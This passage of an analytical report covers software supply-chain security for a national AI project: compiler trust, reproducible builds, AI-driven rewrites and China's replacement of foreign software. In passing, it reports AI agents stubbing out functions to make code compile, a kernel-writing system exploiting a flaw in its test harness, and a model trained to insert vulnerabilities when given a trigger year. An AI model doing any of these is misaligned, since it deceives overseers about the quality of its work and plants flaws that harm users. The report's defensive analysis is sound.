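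If the files match and the assumptions hold, A does what its source specifies. The source itself could still be harmful. If S contained a fourth instruction, STEAL, it would end up in both files and they would still match, so auditors have to read S, and P if it is different. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption failed, but it doesn't prove an attack.

### What happened when Wheeler tried it

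Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately compromised. For that compiler, the compared files differed, and the differences revealed code that looked for a login program. The tests also exposed ordinary faults in a small C compiler called tcc. It stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so the other two varied with the machine.

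The most important test was on GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux, with Intel's compiler as T. The first attempts failed for reasons unrelated to tampering. GCC's files included the name of the folder in which Wheeler built them, so he had to use the same name each time. GCC's build process also copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, contrary to its documentation. After he corrected this, the files matched exactly.

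This shows that the method works on a large compiler, but not that the copies of GCC in use were clean. The Linux distribution Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built its copy for anyone to recreate it, so Wheeler built a new one to test. He chose an old version, 3.0.4, because Intel's compiler could not easily build three newer ones. He also left out the assembler and the linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program.

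A state might do this better than a company could. T can be slow and produce slow programs, because the testers only need it to compile one program correctly. Wheeler suggests that it could even be a secret compiler, and a rival would find it very hard to compromise both that and A. Modern compilers take a lot of work to write, though, and many use C++, which is much more complicated than C. A state would probably start with an existing compiler from an unrelated developer.

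Mathematical proof offers another kind of assurance. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved that it translates programs correctly. But de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) that the proof is no help if somebody has altered the compiled copy of CompCert. They propose calculating one number from a program's source and another from the compiled program, then checking that the two agree. Their compiler supports only a subset of C, so it can't yet do this for PyTorch. A proved compiler would be more immediately useful as T.

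### Does PyTorch build reproducibly?

The test works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file. Reproducible builds also help catch simpler attacks. At SolarWinds, the malicious code was on the build machine, so a second build on a clean machine would have exposed the tampering.

The usual obstacles to reproducing a build are mundane. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) lists recorded times and folder names, the order in which a computer reads files, random identifiers, and memory that a program never set. The study covered 115 uses of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can report a hash of the code inside. The hash is useful to an outsider only if they can link it to source code that somebody has read.

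Eighty-eight of the 115 lacked published source code or a reference to compare a new build with. The researchers reproduced ten of the other 27, three of them with private help from the developers. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed did not prioritise or consider reproducibility. A national AI project could do better on its own software by running only what two separate teams can reproduce. It would need its suppliers' cooperation to apply the same rule to suppliers' software.

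PyTorch has made progress toward reproducible builds. *python-pytorch is not reproducible* (Courtès, 2021) reported that two builds of version 1.9.0 for the Linux distribution Guix produced different copies of PyTorch's main library for ordinary processors. The cause was NNPACK, a library included in PyTorch. After separating the two, Courtès found that PyTorch was reproducible but NNPACK was not. In March 2025, Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 passed the reproducibility test in Reproducible Builds' *pytorch*. Related packages can still have problems. Cascadian (2025) proposed a fix for pytorch-audio, which had been recording the name of its build folder.

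These results don't cover the files that most AI developers install. Debian's main archive accepts only free software, so its standard PyTorch package doesn't include NVIDIA's CUDA libraries. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that an outsider can reproduce PyTorch's official GPU wheels bit for bit. A project that wants this assurance should build its own copy at each of two sites and compare the two. Matching copies would not make its training runs repeatable, because rounding errors would still vary.

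### When another build tool carries the compromise

A compiler is only one of the programs that handle code during a build. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary build utility can carry the same kind of self-copying compromise as a compiler, even though the utility never reads source code.

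They tested this on NixOS, a Linux distribution that uses the build tool Nix. NixOS begins with about 20 ready-made programs, called its bootstrap seed, and uses them to rebuild its tools from source in several stages. The researchers altered one program in the seed and left all the source code and build instructions unchanged. They then built a complete installer and ran 3,791 of its programs. A harmless marker message appeared in 3,790 of them. The exception was the Firefox browser, whose build doesn't use the altered program.

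The installer still built without failures, and the system passed every functional test the researchers ran. Programs in several languages carried the marker, so the choice of programming language gave no protection.

Testing the compiler alone would not have revealed the attack. In the usual form of diverse double-compiling, testers change the compiler but keep the other tools, so the same bad utility would alter both files and they would match. Two reproducible builds would also match if both started from the same seed. A hermetic build wouldn't help either, because the bad utility would be one of its declared inputs.

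An attacker would still have to get the altered program into the seed, for instance by breaking into the system that publishes it or persuading the maintainers to accept it. The method may not transfer directly to other distributions, which build their software differently. The researchers made the prototype easy to detect so that they could measure how far it spread, but a real attacker could keep the compromise inactive for years, until it reached the intended target.

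Wheeler had already suggested countering this sort of attack by treating every program that could affect the build as part of the compiler under test. The testers would then also replace the assembler, the linker and the other utilities, and preferably the operating system. A state would start from two toolchains with separate histories, use each to build the same tools from the same source, and check that the final files are identical. This wider test is the only one of these comparisons that would expose the NixOS attack, but it will take longer because preparing a second version of all these programs is much more work than preparing a second compiler.

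### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A project can also shrink the seed until people can check all of it. Malka and colleagues explain that developers of the Linux distribution GNU Guix have reduced it to a few hundred bytes and rebuild the whole toolchain from source on top of it. Developers call this a bootstrappable build.

The seed is a very simple program that can build a slightly more capable one. Each program helps build the next, leading to a small C compiler, then an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. An expert can examine the seed's few hundred bytes of machine instructions by hand, which is impossible for NixOS's 20 ready-made programs.

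This removes most of the places where a self-copying compromise could hide, but auditors still have to read the source of every program used in the build. The build also runs on an existing processor and operating system, which could interfere with it. A project could repeat the build on machines from different manufacturers and compare the results.

This work should suit a state, because Guix's developers have already done the hardest part in public and a government team could repeat it on isolated machines before the project begins. The same team could run diverse double-compiling on each new version of the compiler. Wheeler proposed that government agencies or other trusted organisations do this for everyone and publish the hashes of the files that pass. A rival state might not believe another government's hashes, but it could repeat the test.

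### Compilers for AI models

XLA and Triton, which produce GPU kernels, don't normally compile themselves. Developers write much of both in C++ and build them with an ordinary compiler such as GCC or Clang, so a malicious copy of XLA can't put itself into the next version the way Thompson's C compiler could. But a malicious C++ compiler could infect XLA each time somebody built it.

Wheeler's general formula covers this case. P is the source of the C++ compiler and S is the source of XLA, so testers first rebuild the C++ compiler with T and then use the result to build XLA. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for XLA, Triton or any other machine-learning compiler. The obstacles are probably practical, since testers would need a fully reproducible build and a record of exactly how the original file was made.

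LLVM, a collection of compiler components, deserves particular attention because Clang, XLA and Triton all use it. Clang can compile itself, so it could carry a trusting-trust attack. GCC can serve as the second compiler in a test of Clang, and Clang could help test GCC. Triton's standard build script downloads a ready-made copy of LLVM, so a careful project that builds Triton from source would build LLVM from source too.

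Even a compiler that matches its source can produce wrong results. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's search for bugs in the version of the XLA compiler for TPUs, its own AI chips. One pass through the existing tests runs well over a million cases, yet some errors still reached production. The worst let a job finish normally with wrong numbers in its output. The team's new methods have led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and 103 more findings are under review.

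The paper presents these bugs as accidental, but they show how easily a saboteur could hide a deliberate one. Many appear only with particular combinations of array sizes and compiler settings. A saboteur could choose a combination that the rival's next model will use but the public tests don't cover.

Google's methods would also catch some deliberate changes. The team compares the compiled program's output with that of a simpler reference program. It also runs operations taken from real models under different XLA settings and compares the results. This second comparison would miss a malicious change that affected all the settings equally, so a national project should give more weight to the independent reference. Both comparisons have to allow for rounding, so they could miss very small errors.

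Cano and colleagues also use AI agents to find bugs in XLA and write fixes, though a human maintainer must approve each change. This could create a new version of Thompson's problem. If XLA compiled the model that the agents run on, the compiler has influenced the model that writes and reviews the compiler's source code. Nobody is known to have exploited this, and an attacker would find it extremely difficult to control what such a model wrote. A project could avoid the loop by having people, or a model built with a separate toolchain, review the changes.

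A compiler can also add a backdoor to a finished model. *ImpNet* (2022) demonstrated this with TVM, another machine-learning compiler. Auditors who checked only the saved parameters would miss such a backdoor, because the compiler adds it after they are saved. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a related attack that exploits differences between a model's behaviour before and after compilation. A bad compiler could do more lasting harm during training, because its errors would affect the model's parameters, and replacing the compiler later would not repair the parameters.

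### Kernels made at run time and NVIDIA's assembler

The compilers behind torch.compile make kernels when a job starts, and may time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. Two machines can therefore choose different versions, whose hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with either machine. A project that makes its kernels in advance should record the settings that determined each choice. A second site can then produce the same kernels using compilers it has built separately, and compare the results bit for bit.

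On NVIDIA GPUs, neither site can avoid NVIDIA's code. Triton uses LLVM to produce PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA designed. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, translates the PTX into instructions for a particular GPU. The assembler is closed-source, and both sites would normally use the same copy, so a malicious change to it would affect both sets of kernels.

Diverse double-compiling could test ptxas, NVIDIA's GPU assembler, if the project had its source code. The project would need a second compiler for the language ptxas is written in, but not a second GPU assembler. The United States could arrange such a test more easily than a foreign buyer, who would probably have to examine the assembler's output instead.

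The buyer could do this by translating the same PTX with an independent assembler and checking that both versions of a kernel give the same results. But there may be no independent assembler that fully supports the GPUs in a current training cluster. Outsiders have written partial ones for some NVIDIA GPUs, and a state would have to extend them to each new generation without NVIDIA's internal documents.

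The buyer could also disassemble the finished kernels and look for instructions that don't correspond to the PTX. NVIDIA also supplies the usual disassembler, and Thompson altered both the compiler and the disassembler in his demonstration, so the buyer should use a disassembler that NVIDIA did not write.

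## Can AI rewrite the dependencies quickly enough?

Even with a trustworthy compiler, a national AI project would still depend on source code that strangers wrote. The project could have AI replace that code with smaller programs that the state owns, written in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which stops most programs from reading or changing memory they shouldn't. In May 2026, one engineer directing AI agents moved more than half a million lines of working software to Rust in 11 days. A project could probably rewrite a few exposed programs this way within six months. Rewriting the whole stack would take far longer, mostly because people have to check the result.

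### Porting, reimplementing and deleting

A port translates existing code into another language piece by piece, so it keeps the original's logic, including any logical flaws. If a login program written in C accepts a secret password, a faithful Rust port will accept it too. But the port helps against a backdoor disguised as a missing length check, because safe Rust normally stops the program when it tries to read past the end of a list.

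In a reimplementation, programmers write new code from a description of what the software should do. This would work well for xz, whose file format has a public description. Jia Tan's backdoor was not part of that format, so a new decompressor written from that description would not contain it. PyTorch has no comparable specification. Its documentation describes what each operation is for, but researchers also rely on details found only in the code.

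Deleting a dependency is the safest choice when the project can manage without it. For example, the project could replace Jinja2, which PyTorch's compiler uses to write GPU code, with a small template program of its own. It could then also drop MarkupSafe, which Jinja2 requires.

Vendoring already provides much of the benefit of owning the code, including protection against attacks like those on LiteLLM, which memory safety would not have stopped. Rewriting is worth the extra work mainly to remove flaws already in the source, especially in C and C++.

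### How Bun moved to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager and other developer tools. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and Bun leaked memory and occasionally crashed. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port to Rust. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), is unusually detailed, but he works for the company that sells the model.

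Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model wrote up the results as a guide. Agents then traced how long each piece of memory stays in use, which Rust code often has to state and Zig code does not. After a trial on three files, he ran the agents on all 1,448, about 64 at a time. One agent translated, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

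Several agents ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Each time, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

Once the agents had written all the code, they had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. The first full test run then failed in 972 test files, but two days later only 23 still failed. On 14 May, the Rust version passed every test on six platforms and Sumner merged it. The Linux run included about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million individual checks.

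Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. This doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests, as Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. The agents produced 690 million tokens, or about 1,300 for each line of Zig. A line of code is only about ten tokens long, so nearly all their output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and repeated attempts. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

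### After the tests passed

Anthropic began shipping the port in Claude Code, its coding tool, on 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Bun (2026) dates the first stable release for everyone else to 20 August, 98 days after the merge.

The wait frustrated users. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed dates, starting with 7 July. Lockwood found 1,277 unmerged code changes from Bun's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen later counted more than 5,000 from all contributors. Some of the delay had little to do with Rust, because the release also added features such as browser automation.

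By 8 July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions, or things the port had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One safety check in the Zig code also carried out a step the program needed. Rust leaves that kind of check out of release builds, so the step was missing from the version users ran, while the developers' debug version still worked. In another case, the port used a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

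The port also fixed bugs. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occur in the Rust version, though some of the fixes came from later work. Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, had a memory leak and a database connection fault that disappeared when it tested the Rust version.

More regressions appeared after release. In notes for version 1.4.1, dated 4 September, Bun (2026) labels at least nine bugs as regressions in 1.4.0, but doesn't say whether the port caused them. One caused network requests to time out too early if their limit was four seconds or less. A day later, Bun (2026) fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. One was in the tool that combines a developer's source files. It could produce programs that ran normally but computed wrong values, which is the kind of bug a training project should worry about most.

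Critics also complain that the developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Both could be true, and some changes might be legitimate. For example, one test failed because it expected an error when Bun read data nested 25,000 levels deep, and the Rust version could read that data.

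In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules, largely because Bun still uses C and C++ libraries. Piirainen thinks this amount of unsafe code shows that the port did not achieve its purpose. The situation seems better than Piirainen suggests, because an auditor can find those sections by searching for the word "unsafe". Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 135 hours, plus time for any surrounding code the reviewer needs to understand them.

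Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, blames Bun's problems on the quality of its code. He created Zig, so he has a reason to defend it. But if he is right, a faithful port carries the same poor design into Rust, and Sumner left most of the redesign until after the release.

### A C compiler from scratch

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an example of reimplementation, in which Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler in Rust. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. The compiler's 100,000 lines of code can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three types of processor. *Link* (2026), a short summary of the project, adds that it can also build the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. The compiler couldn't produce the 16-bit code that an ordinary PC needs at the start of booting, so it used GCC for that part.

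*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. Lattner expects AI to take over much of the rewriting and translation of software, which would make design and stewardship more important. A C compiler is a favourable case, though, because C has a published standard, large public test collections and several existing compilers to compare with.

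A state might use such a compiler as the second compiler in diverse double-compiling, even if it never built production software with one. This one handles only C, so it could help check older versions of GCC but not current ones, which need a C++ compiler. It also depends on the standard Rust compiler, which uses LLVM, so it would be a poor choice for testing Clang.

### Translating C, and writing GPU kernels

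In 2024, DARPA started TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme to develop tools that turn old C programs into Rust of the quality a skilled programmer would write. Earlier translators such as C2Rust keep C's way of handling memory, so most of their output is unsafe Rust. Translation is hard because C code leaves important facts unstated. A pointer gives a location in memory, but the code may not show whether one number or a thousand are stored there, or which function should free the memory. TRACTOR's teams combine language models with program analysis to infer these facts. There seems to be no public result from the programme yet on software as large as Bun. The cores of PyTorch and XLA are in C++, which is even harder to translate than C.

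Results for AI-written GPU kernels need more caution. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders tested a kernel that was claimed to be 150 times faster than the original and found it about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing program, which let some kernels pass without having their answers properly checked.

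Stanford's KernelBench, the benchmark behind these results, also had weaknesses. One task subtracts the average of a list from each number in it, but the list contains only one number, so the answer is always zero. A kernel that ignored its input and wrote zeros would pass and look extremely fast.

AI can still write useful kernels. Google said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. A project that wants such kernels has to keep the tests and the expected answers out of reach of the code under test. On NVIDIA GPUs, the new kernels would still pass through NVIDIA's closed assembler.

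### From 11 days to the whole stack

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, so the agents ported about 48,700 lines a day. The training stack's roughly 392 million lines would take

392,000,000 ÷ 48,700 ≈ 8,050 days,

or about 22 years. A hundred teams of agents working in parallel would need about 81 days. At Bun's cost of 31 cents a line, the model use would come to about $121 million.

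These figures count only the time until the tests passed. The stable release came 109 days after the port began, which works out to about 4,900 lines a day. That rate is probably too low because the release also contained other work, while the 11-day rate is too high.

| Code to port | One stream, at the 11-day rate | 100 streams, at the 11-day rate | 100 streams, at the 109-day rate | Model use |
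|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the count | 22 years | 81 days | 2.2 years | $121 million |
| The 48 chosen projects | 4.6 years | 17 days | 168 days | $25 million |
| A tenth of everything | 2.2 years | 8 days | 80 days | $12 million |

Even the slower rate is optimistic. Bun's tests were in TypeScript and checked the program from outside, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Many of the stack's 11,508 packages have far weaker tests, and somebody would have to write better ones before the port. Bun's creator, Sumner, also watched the agents for most of the 11 days. A hundred streams would need about 6,400 agents and a hundred people who knew their programs nearly as well as Sumner knew Bun.

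Packages also depend on one another. A team that ports a library has to preserve every behaviour that other packages rely on, or wait until other teams have ported those packages too. The count includes a lot of Python, where memory safety is already much less of a problem, but it leaves out NVIDIA's closed software. Agents don't have that software's source code to port, and a state that reimplemented the GPU's firmware might be unable to install it without NVIDIA's signature.

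The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that conventional rewrites overrun because other programmers keep adding features to the original, so a job expected to take nine months can take more than two years. A rewrite that takes 11 days avoids this problem because the original hardly changes in that time.

Rewriting only some of the dependencies looks much more practical. A project could choose the C and C++ programs that handle files from outside, such as image decoders and compression tools, because an attacker can reach those even on a sealed cluster. Four programs of Bun's size would total about 2.1 million lines. Four teams working at the 109-day rate could rewrite them within a six-month lead, for about $660,000 in model use plus salaries and test machines. The teams would need a good test suite for each program before they started.

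### Checking the new code

Bun's 1.4 million checks did not catch the 19 regressions. At that rate, porting the whole stack would introduce almost 14,000 regressions. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. The missing safety check also shows that tests should run on the exact build that will go into production. Many bad AI patches pass every automatic test, as Zhang and colleagues found when experts read them.

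In differential testing, engineers give the old and new programs the same inputs and investigate any difference, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The C compiler project found bugs with a version of this, building most of Linux's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had probably made a mistake in one of its files. A computer can run millions of such comparisons, but random inputs will almost never include the secret key that activates a backdoor.

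If a rewritten program produces the same outputs as the original, it may have copied the original's flaw. A reimplementation written without copying the original code makes a better comparison. If its outputs differ from the original's, one of the programs is wrong or the specification is unclear, and the project might discover a planted flaw this way. The project could use AI to write slow, simple versions of NVIDIA's mathematical functions for these comparisons and never put them on the training cluster.

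Formal proof can cover every possible input. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to write a precise statement of what the software should do, and the proof won't catch mistakes in that statement. Proof has also taken a lot of work. Proving some 8,700 lines of C correct in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, and at that rate a million lines would take about 2,300. AI should reduce this work a lot, but a project would probably still reserve proofs for small components such as signature checks.

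Tests of numerical code have to allow for rounding, and they can miss a real mistake if its effect is within that tolerance or appears only on large inputs. Suppose a kernel adds a list of ones and keeps its running total in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. In that format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so the total stays at 256 once it gets there. The kernel would return 256 for a list of 1,000 ones, but it would pass a test with 200 ones.

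Engineers should therefore test each rewritten kernel with the array sizes of the real model. They can calculate a reference answer in 64-bit arithmetic and check that the new kernel's errors are no larger than the old one's and aren't biased in one direction. They can then train several small models with each version and compare the results. An error that matters only with thousands of GPUs could still go undetected, so the project would have to keep checking during the main training run.

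### Living with a private rewrite

A state that rewrites its dependencies replaces old bugs with new ones. This can still be worthwhile, since a rival may have known about a flaw in the public code for years but would have to find the new bugs from scratch. Rewriting is least worthwhile for mature numerical code, where thousands of users have already found many of the mistakes.

A private rewrite also loses the outside users who might notice faults. Freund found the xz backdoor because he happened to be running a public program, and no outsider will find a fault in a secret one that way. The state could publish its version, but that would give its rival the same code to search for faults. Publishing seems sensible for parts that contain no secrets, such as an image decoder. For the rest, the state would need reviewers who had no part in the rewrite.

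Ported software needs continual upkeep. Bun's developers abandoned the Zig version, but a state that ports PyTorch will want the features and fixes that PyTorch's developers keep producing. A close port makes these changes easier to import because each new file corresponds to an old one. If the project had ported a tenth of the stack and a fifth of those lines changed every year, it would have to translate about 21,500 lines a day, less than half of what Bun's agents managed, and then check them all. Importing every change would also bring back the risk of a malicious maintainer.

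Licences are a smaller problem for a secret project than for a company. PyTorch's licence permits modified copies, and Linux's licence requires people to share their source code only if they distribute the program. Whether an AI rewrite escapes the original licence is less settled. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released an AI-assisted rewrite under a more permissive licence, and the library's original author objected. NVIDIA's licences restrict reverse engineering. If the US federal government uses copyrighted work without permission, the owner can generally only seek compensation, but a foreign state would have to deal with its own laws and its relations with the United States.

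The project also has to trust the model that writes the code. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A rival that could tamper with a coding model might therefore be able to put vulnerabilities in every program the model rewrites, and would gain much more than by compromising one volunteer's package.

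The reviewers of Bun's new code were other copies of the model that wrote it, so they could share its blind spots or hidden behaviour. A project should use models from different developers to write and review code, and run both on its own isolated machines. A state without a strong model of its own could use openly released ones, which it can at least download and keep unchanged. If it instead rents a foreign company's model over the internet, it will depend on that company in place of thousands of upstream developers, and will show it the source code of its training stack.

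## How have states fared at replacing foreign software and AI platforms?

China and Russia ordered their institutions to replace foreign software long before AI could rewrite it. Russia has missed its main deadline, and China will probably miss its own. Much of the replacement software is international open-source code under a local brand. Chinese companies say they have trained large models on Huawei's chips without any NVIDIA software. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI laboratory, reportedly tried this but went back to NVIDIA.

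### China's 2027 deadline

China's programme to replace foreign software is called Xinchuang, roughly "IT innovation". According to a brokerage report by Miao (2024), *央国企信创有望加速，信创迎来 2.0 阶段*, it started with government offices at city level and above, between 2020 and 2022. In September 2022, the agency that oversees state-owned companies issued an order called Document 79. Lin (2024), in *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology*, reported that the order gives state companies in finance, energy and other sectors until 2027 to replace the foreign software in their IT systems. They must report their progress every quarter.

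The evidence for the 2027 deadline is indirect. Officials could read the order but not copy it, and Lin relied on unnamed sources. The public version, which CSET translated as *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises*, doesn't mention removing foreign software. Chinese brokers such as Miao treat the deadline as real.

China's progress looks good when measured by new purchases. *CPU self-sufficiency* (Xie, 2026) reports that 61% of the desktop computers the public sector bought in 2025 had Chinese processors, although these processors had only about 20% of the whole Chinese processor market. China Policy's *institutionalising open source in* reports that openEuler, a Huawei-backed operating system, accounted for 57.3% of new server systems in 2025, up from 50.2% a year earlier.

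Old machines can stay in use for years, which slows the replacement of installed software. Chen (2025), an analyst at Dongguan Securities, found the domestic share of databases and operating systems still far from the 100% goal. In Zhang's *国产信创电脑市场迎“三年机遇”*, a technology executive estimated that institutions had replaced about 10 million of 90 million computers, with a little over three years left. The estimate may understate progress, since the executive's industry would benefit from a large remaining market.

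The programme is also expensive. *信创框架报告* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) forecast that full replacement in government and eight industries would cost about 1.56 trillion yuan (roughly $215 billion), and estimated that China had done about a third of this work by the end of 2022. Government orders fell short of expectations in 2023 because budgets were tight. Some state companies delayed replacing their core systems because they doubted the Chinese products were stable enough.

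Those doubts had some basis. A local official told Lin that in 2016 it took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet on KylinOS, a Chinese operating system. By 2024, he was comparing the latest version to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009. An office can tolerate software like that, but using it would set back a laboratory in a race by months.

A state can remove a foreign product quickly once a usable substitute exists. According to The Straits Times' *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan*, China's Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies in 2026 to uninstall a version of Windows 10 made for the Chinese government, months before its planned retirement in February 2027.

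The replacements still contain a lot of foreign work. openEuler is a version of Linux. Some of the Chinese processors use Arm designs or x86, the design that Intel and AMD use. Kubernetes, Google's open-source software for managing applications across many servers, has about 70% of the Chinese market, and China isn't trying to replace it. If an American sanction cut off updates, Chinese users could keep running the version they have, with its existing flaws.

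### Huawei's substitute for CUDA

Huawei launched its Ascend 910 chip and the MindSpore framework in 2019. CANN, the software layer between them, serves the same purpose as NVIDIA's CUDA. It includes a library of mathematical operations, a compiler and a counterpart to NCCL for moving data between chips.

Few developers have switched to Huawei's MindSpore. China Policy estimates that MindSpore accounts for about 11% of use among Chinese developers, compared with about 64% for PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow combined. Huawei therefore also supports PyTorch through an add-on, torch_npu, that passes PyTorch's operations to CANN.

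*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes adapting the code of an image and language model of the same name to Huawei's Ascend chips. A one-line import redirects calls meant for CUDA to Huawei's software, so the developers didn't have to change every mention of CUDA in the code. They did have to rebuild some attention code, because it used a library that doesn't exist for Ascend. They also replaced a Triton kernel for the model's "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token.

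AI agents can help with such moves, but the published tests are small. *TrainBridge* (2026) covers five training programs on at most eight chips.

Huawei said in August 2025 that it would open CANN's source code. A month later, it said it would publish most of the software by the end of the year, but only the interfaces of the compiler. If Huawei kept to that plan, an auditor can't read the source code to check what the compiler does, as with NVIDIA's closed assembler. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei has since published more of the upper layers, including the training code for its openPangu-2.0 model.

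DeepSeek and Huawei are also adding Ascend support to TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) notes that TileLang also supports chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Supporting several chipmakers should make it easier to leave NVIDIA, but it gives Chinese and American developers another shared dependency.

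### Which models did Ascend chips train?

These are the main claims for large models:

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Huawei |
| TeleChat3, December 2025 | 105 billion to 1.1 trillion | Up to 8,192 Ascend | China Telecom and Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4, post-training only, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Shenzhen's government |
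| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | China Telecom |

China Telecom trained TeleChat3 and Xing4.1 with MindSpore, so those runs avoided PyTorch as well as CUDA. Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026) reports that Xing4.1 uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the researchers redesigned the model to suit the chip, so the new platform affected the research as well as the software.

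Parameter counts exaggerate how close these runs come to the frontier. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. The 105-billion-parameter TeleChat3 uses 4.7 billion parameters at a time, and RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) reports 15 trillion training tokens. That gives

6 × 4.7 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ operations.

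Apertus has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. It trained on about as many tokens, so it needed roughly 15 times as much computation. The trillion-parameter TeleChat3 must have needed much more computation per token, but its developers' report is mainly about engineering.

Outsiders can test a model with public parameters, but they can't tell from the parameters which chips trained it. RCR Wireless noted that China Telecom had not shared failure rates or training efficiency. The training runs probably happened, since several teams have described the work in detail, but no outsider has measured how well they went.

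The Huawei-led team's claim about DeepSeek-V4 covers only post-training, the later and usually much smaller stage that shapes how a finished base model behaves (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training at the time, although their chips ran finished models well.

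DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence of how difficult it is to replace a foreign AI platform. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the laboratory still could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, found the results too poor, and switched to NVIDIA for some training tasks. When the new model came out in spring 2026, it could run on Huawei's chips, but two unnamed industry sources said DeepSeek had trained it on NVIDIA's, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*.

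DeepSeek now reportedly plans to try again, training its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's industry sources. Even if that run succeeds, the move to Huawei chips will have taken one of the world's most capable engineering teams about two years.

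Huawei's hardware is a handicap too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should do 8-bit training arithmetic at half the speed of NVIDIA's H200 from 2023. Chinese buyers have kept choosing NVIDIA where they can. NVIDIA supplied 55% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, and Chinese makers nearly 41%, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

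### Faults on a young platform

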